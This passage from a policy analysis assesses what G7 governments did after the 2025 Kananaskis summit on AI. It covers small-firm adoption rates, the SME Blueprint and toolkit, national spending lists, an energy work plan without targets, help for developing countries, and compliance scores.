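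Individual governments have spent money on their own programmes. The UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* has well over a thousand times the budget of the Grand Challenge. Unlike the G7 contest, it also offers companies a government body as an early customer. Its challenges include connecting frontier AI to defence systems and testing the security of AI agents. However, the competition is a national programme for British companies and isn't evidence that G7 ministers carried out their joint task.

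Goheen and van Nieuwstadt present the Challenge and GAIN as efforts to scale up AI in the public sector. But their examples of "substantial progress" are a €200 billion EU investment initiative and national schemes for smaller firms.

### Safeguards and a critic's objections

Zoe Brown (2025), an intern at the Institute for Advanced Study, an American research centre, compiled 57 uses of AI by G7 governments from official websites, company websites and news reports. About two thirds were in public safety, defence and the military. Brown argued that this was at odds with the leaders' talk of better public services and risked pushing governments towards surveillance. To address this, Brown proposed public registries of government AI systems and more use of AI in areas such as education and health.

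The two-thirds figure is at most a rough starting point for judging later progress. Almost half of the 57 uses were American, which Brown attributes to uneven disclosure, and the security total includes office tasks such as summarising documents at the Department of Homeland Security. Brown published the brief only three months after the summit, when governments had had little time to act on the statement.

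Brown's complaint about disclosure is stronger. Some governments name a system without explaining its purpose, or give the purpose without naming the system, and private suppliers often have no duty to reveal more. The Roadmap only partly addresses this. Officials are to complete "required" privacy and algorithmic impact assessments, so the scope depends on each country's existing rules. They are also to "consider" consistent transparency measures and develop a framework for human oversight, but the Roadmap doesn't specify which decisions a person must make. It includes no instruction to publish the assessments, name suppliers or enter the system in a public register.

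No G7 government seems to have replied to Brown directly. The closest thing to a reply is the Directory, which lists registers for Canada and Germany, two of the three countries that Brown said had not yet published one. Canada describes its register as an early version, meant to gather views from partners and the public on what later versions should contain.

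## What came of the promises on small businesses, energy and developing countries?

Within six months of Kananaskis, G7 ministers had a blueprint and a toolkit for small firms and a work plan on energy. There is less evidence of new action. Much of the money members reported came from programmes they already had, the energy plan has no targets, and developing countries got little beyond continued work on existing projects.

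### The gap between large and small firms

Canada asked the OECD to study AI use in small firms before the ministers met, and helped pay for the work. According to the OECD's *AI adoption by small and medium-sized enterprises* (2025), 40% of firms with 250 or more employees in OECD countries used AI in 2024 or the latest year with data. The share was 20.4% for firms with 50 to 249 employees and 11.9% for those with 10 to 49. Small firms are less than a third as likely as large firms to use AI, a wider gap than in cloud computing, where they are about half as likely to buy the service.

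The table combines the OECD's notes on methods with the national figures in the G7's *SME AI adoption blueprint*. The rates cover businesses in general. The gap is the large firms' rate divided by the small firms' rate.

| Country | Firms using AI, 2024 | Firms using AI, 2025 | Gap | Employees in a "small" firm | Employees in a "large" firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 6.1% | 12.2% | 1.90 | 5–19 | 100+ |
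| France | 9.9% | – | 3.85 | 10–49 | 250+ |
| Germany | 19.8% | – | 2.85 | 10–49 | 250+ |
| Italy | 8.2% | – | 4.72 | 10–49 | 250+ |
| Japan | 18.4% | – | 2.01 | 100–199 | 300+ |
| United Kingdom | 16.1% | 20.5% | 1.89 | 10–49 | 250+ |
| United States | 6.2% | 9.3% | 1.67 | 20–49 | 250+ |

These figures don't reliably rank the countries. Japan's "small" firms would be medium-sized in Europe, which probably makes its gap look narrower, and its survey asks about AI and connected devices together. *Artificial intelligence adoption by small- and medium-sized enterprises*, a companion report by Guerrero from Canada's three national AI institutes, gives the usual Canadian definition of an SME as any business with fewer than 500 employees. Some of Canada's "large" firms are SMEs by that definition. In Britain, estimates for small and medium-sized firms range from about 8–10% to 23–26%, depending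 on the survey.

The American gap is the smallest partly because large American firms also report little use. The Blueprint puts their rate at 7.2%, compared with 48.2% for large German firms. But 7.2% is lower than the 2025 rate for all American firms, so the two American figures probably come from different dates.

The trend within each country is more reliable, and it is upward in all of them. Canada's rate doubled in a year. The statement can't have caused that increase, because the Canadian figure is for the second quarter of 2025, which ended 13 days after the summit.

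Getting more firms to use AI may not make them much more productive. The OECD reports that firms that use AI are often at least 4% more productive than firms of similar size in the same sector, and sometimes more than 15%. However, firms that are already competitive and digitally skilled are more likely to adopt AI, and the advantage shrinks once researchers account for that. Only 29% of SMEs that use generative AI use it in their core activities. A government that only pays for chatbot subscriptions may therefore raise adoption without doing much for growth.

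### A blueprint with four kinds of firm

Canada launched the Blueprint in Montréal on 9 December 2025, at a meeting of the G7's industry, digital and technology ministers. The Blueprint uses an OECD classification that sorts small firms by how complex their AI tools are, how widely they use them, and how far they have gone digital. It uses the name "AI Transformers" for the most advanced group, which the OECD called "AI Champions".

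| Type | How the firm uses AI | What it needs most | Example in the Blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | Ready-made tools for isolated tasks | Awareness, affordable internet and cloud services, basic training | A coffee roaster that uses ChatGPT for product descriptions and marketing emails |
| Optimiser | Ready-made tools across several parts of the business | Help with coordination, governance and safe use | A bag manufacturer that analyses its production capacity and automates workflows |
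| Explorer | Custom or sector-specific tools on a limited scale | Computing power, good data, specialists | A wholesaler whose AI agents answer questions, translate chats and support negotiations |
| Transformer | AI in most operations and decisions | Frameworks for growing responsibly | A biotech firm that built its own models to find treatments for rare diseases |

The classification is meant to stop governments from offering every firm the same help. For instance, a complicated tax incentive for custom software would be useless to a coffee roaster that lacks decent broadband.

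The Blueprint's recommendations cover connectivity, AI infrastructure, business strategy and culture, skills, finance, and regulatory guidance. Governments should keep investing in rural broadband, open shared computing facilities to small firms, and improve access to data and open-source AI. Firms should write their own adoption roadmaps and begin with pilots. The Blueprint also recommends joint training and internships that place AI specialists in small companies. The financial measures include loan guarantees, joint purchases of AI licences, and business advice that comes with a loan from a local bank. Regulators should provide simple compliance checklists, and G7 countries should keep making their rules more compatible.

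These are reasonable ideas, and the classification helps officials match them to firms. But the Blueprint doesn't estimate the cost of the measures or rank them by effect, so a government that could fund only one of the six areas would not learn which to choose.

The ministers also kept some distance from the Blueprint. The leaders had promised a "common" blueprint, but in an accompanying statement (G7, 2025) the ministers "welcome" a document "developed by the Canadian Presidency with input from G7 partners". They "see value in" faster public and private investment, which is weaker than the Blueprint's recommendation that "G7 countries should strengthen SME access to AI compute infrastructure".

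Companies were supposed to be able to replicate the business examples. In one, a very small company worked with a regional innovation hub to build a robot that picks strawberries grown without soil. The robot combines cameras, precision grippers and motion planning, and it reduced fruit damage by 20% and labour costs by 30%. According to the heading, it harvests "with 95% accuracy", but the description gives 95% as the accuracy of detection, and a robot can detect a ripe strawberry but fail to pick it. The description also omits the company's name, its country and the cost of the project, all of which another grower would want to know before trying the same thing.

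Guerrero gives more practical lessons from the institutes' work with Canadian firms and from cases across the G7. Most small firms buy ready-made tools, and they do best with a narrow, well-defined task, early support from managers and practical training. Data is a common obstacle, because many firms keep inconsistent records in systems that don't connect. Many also run a successful pilot but lack the staff or business plan to expand it.

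### The toolkit and the talent exchange

The leaders promised a toolkit for organisations that deploy AI, which led to the G7's *Toolkit for Small and Medium-Sized Enterprises (SMEs) Deploying Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The toolkit is meant to help small firms deploy AI in line with the Hiroshima process's guiding principles. It draws on an online workshop held on 24 July 2025 and a follow-up survey.

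In their Montréal declaration, the G7 ministers also encouraged the OECD to explore guidance that would help users understand the reports AI developers file under the Hiroshima framework.

The talent exchange was still a plan when the members described their progress. Canada intended to run it through Mitacs, a Canadian organisation that connects researchers and students with businesses. According to the G7 members' list of measures, Mitacs would put out a targeted call for proposals in 2026 and promote three of its programmes as suitable for different stages of AI adoption. This outreach was to "help gauge the level of interest". The plan would mainly advertise existing Canadian programmes to more people. It doesn't specify a budget or number of places, and it covers only exchanges between Canada and other members, so an Italian student could not use it to work in Japan.

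### Old money and new

The same list sets out the programmes through which each member is carrying out the AI Adoption Roadmap, the leaders' annex on small firms.

| Member | Main sum on the list | Measure for small firms |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | C$925.6 million for computing capacity and AI in the public service | C$174 million over three years for adoption and commercialisation |
| European Union | €200 billion of public and private investment in AI | Part of the same initiative |
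| France | €100 million for breakthrough projects | €24 million fund to guarantee bank loans for AI projects |
| Germany | More than €3.5 billion since 2018 | A "living lab" for trustworthy AI business models |
| Italy | €20 million a year for a national AI institute | Eight centres that offer guidance and training |
| Japan | ¥196.9 billion in the 2025 budget | None named |
| United Kingdom | £2 billion for its AI Opportunities Action Plan | Free access to public supercomputers |
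| United States | No sum | None named |

Much of this was under way before the leaders met. Britain launched its action plan in January 2025, and Japan passed the AI law on its list in May. Germany's total starts seven years before the summit. Of Canada's C$925.6 million, the government had already set aside C$800 million. The remaining C$125.6 million is new, but it is more for computing capacity and the public service than for small firms. The C$174 million that Canada announced at the summit is closer to what the leaders promised.

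These sums cannot sensibly be added together, because the EU's €200 billion includes private investment, Japan's figure covers one budget year, and several entries are for research not specifically related to SMEs. The American entries are policies: the AI Action Plan, executive orders on subjects such as data centres and AI literacy, and the Genesis Mission, which uses government scientific data to train AI for research.

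None of this breaks the leaders' promise to "sustain" investments, and the list explicitly covers "existing and planned" ones. But it shows very little that governments did because of Kananaskis. *Taking Stock of Canada's 2025 G7 Presidency*, from the Italian research institute IAI, is more positive and credits Canada with "rare digital-policy convergence" and with putting earlier G7 work into practice. That fairly describes the agreed texts, but the spending list shows eight members pursuing their own policies.

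### An energy plan without targets

The G7 energy ministers agreed on their Energy and AI Work Plan in Toronto on 30 October 2025, two months before the leaders' deadline, and published it the next day (G7, 2025). Australia, South Korea and Ukraine also endorsed it. According to its *Canada 2025*, the International Energy Agency had helped with the energy part of the leaders' statement. Its executive director attended the Toronto meeting.

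The plan has eight points. To secure enough electricity, ministers want to use many energy sources and put data centres where the local grid has enough capacity. They also want data centres to adjust their demand, and developers to use compressed or single-task models, which can need less power than a large general one. Other points cover using AI in the energy industry, for example to forecast supply and demand, discover materials and shorten regulatory reviews. The last point is about protecting data centres from infiltration and power systems from cyberattack.

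This formally satisfies the leaders' request, but it is a weak work plan because it doesn't assign tasks to particular countries, set deadlines or provide money. Ministers "commit to work with" industry and others, but the work consists largely of "identifying", "exploring", "sharing" and "showcasing". The plan sets no target for efficiency or new generating capacity by which ministers could later be judged.

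The words "climate", "emissions" and "renewable" don't appear either. Ministers refer instead to "applicable international commitments", which lets each country apply its own climate policy. The leaders likewise left clean energy commitments out of that year's documents, according to the *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026).

The energy ministers had wanted to identify voluntary schemes for measuring and reporting AI models' energy use, and this task did lead to further work. In their declaration of 29 May 2026, the G7 digital ministers noted a French overview of such schemes, "as requested under the G7 AI and Energy work plan" (G7, 2026). They still wanted any sharing of knowledge to be voluntary.

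Getting even that far was difficult because the energy impact of AI was a key sticking point with the United States, according to Dawn's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact*. Agence Europe's *G7 agrees to protect minors online* reported that France's digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, had wanted to go further on the sustainability of data centres, but called Washington's recognition of the need to discuss it "a huge step". The step looks smaller given that the American government had already agreed, in the Toronto plan, to promote better measurement of AI's energy and resource needs. France spent much of its effort in 2026 defending a subject that Canada had already got into a written agreement the year before.

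### From small firms to their workers

The digital ministers' other follow-up in 2026 was the SME AI Readiness Tool, a self-assessment for small firms. They developed it with the OECD and the G7's employment officials, building on the Blueprint and the OECD's four types of adopter. Firms will be able to use it to check their knowledge, digital systems and readiness for AI. The ministers planned to offer it to all companies through a G7 AI Training Hub, which the employment group had created.

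The questionnaire is the clearest sign that the Blueprint had a use after Canada's presidency ended. A small business owner is unlikely to read a long policy document but might answer a questionnaire that suggests where to start. The ministers announced no money to help firms act on the results.

The Training Hub is a more concrete step for workers than anything in the Montréal declaration, in which ministers repeated the leaders' promise on science and technology education but announced no programme. Neither the Montréal nor the Paris declaration mentions the voluntary compendium of workplace practices that the leaders promised, though employment ministers may have dealt with it separately.

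The energy plan has the strongest language on jobs. Ministers support "a worker-first approach that does not replace workforces" and want to train existing employees. This goes further than the leaders' general promise to prepare people for change, but it covers only the energy industry, and the ministers place no duty on employers.

### Little to trace for developing countries

The leaders had promised to align their efforts through a list of existing initiatives, so success would be hard to detect. The Montréal declaration doesn't mention developing countries. In Paris the G7 ministers said they would "continue to align" through initiatives such as the AI Hub for Sustainable Development, which connects African innovators with companies and G7 partners. They also welcomed a March 2026 action plan from the Hiroshima process's Friends Group, and more members from developing countries joining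 the group.

Italy launched the AI Hub in June 2025, the month of the Kananaskis summit, but the project grew out of Italy's own G7 presidency. The G7 list describes a digital platform and programmes to provide computing power and infrastructure in Africa. Germany's entry includes FAIR Forward, which has reached more than 180,000 learners in developing countries, though the list doesn't show how many of them joined after the summit.

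Neither ministerial declaration mentions the AI for Development Funders Collaborative, the donors' group that interested members had planned to strengthen. The declarations also give no total for joint funding or computing capacity. Members may well have coordinated their aid better, but they have published nothing that would let a partner government in Africa or Asia check whether they did.

### High scores for easy promises

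The Toronto researchers' final scores look much better than this record. Van Nieuwstadt and Goheen assessed 20 of the summit's commitments, using public information about what members did between 18 June 2025 and 1 June 2026. On each commitment, a member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failing to comply or acting against the promise. The researchers average the eight members' scores and convert the result to a percentage, so −1 becomes 0%, 0 becomes 50% and +1 becomes 100%.

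On investment in SME adoption, for example, six members scored +1 and two scored 0. The average is 0.75, or 88% after rounding.

| Promise | Score | Members with partial marks |
|---|---|---|
| Work with partner countries to close digital divides | 94% | Germany |
| Sustain investments in AI adoption by SMEs | 88% | Japan, United States |
| Adopt AI for secure and affordable energy systems | 88% | Japan, United Kingdom |
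| Average of all 20 promises from the summit | 80% | – |

The SME score had been 75% in December 2025. Japan and the United States got partial marks, and they are the only members whose entries on the Roadmap list include nothing for small firms. The scores therefore reflect real differences between governments.

The results for these three promises are a poor measure of the AI statement as a whole. They are the only ones from the statement among the 20 promises the researchers assessed. None concerns AI in government, so the results don't reflect the Grand Challenge or the G7 AI Network. The energy promise is about using AI to run power systems, which a member could do well even while its data centres overloaded the grid. The researchers didn't assess the request for a work plan. The promise on digital divides covers more than AI.

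The weak verb in the SME promise also made high scores easier to get, since a government could earn full marks by continuing programmes it had before the summit. A high score shows that the government kept those programmes, but not that Kananaskis changed its policy or that small firms benefited.

Between 2023 and 2025, the share of small firms using AI across OECD countries rose from 7% to 17.5%, but they fell another 11 percentage points behind larger firms, according to *SME AI adoption gap widens* (2026) from the ICSB, an international small-business association. A 2026 OECD survey found that 61% of SMEs used AI, though most were still at an early stage, as Entnerd's *OECD Study* reported. This figure is much higher partly because the survey counted any application with AI in it. The 2023–2025 data end only weeks after ministers published the Blueprint, so they can't show whether any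 government's use of it helped small firms catch up.
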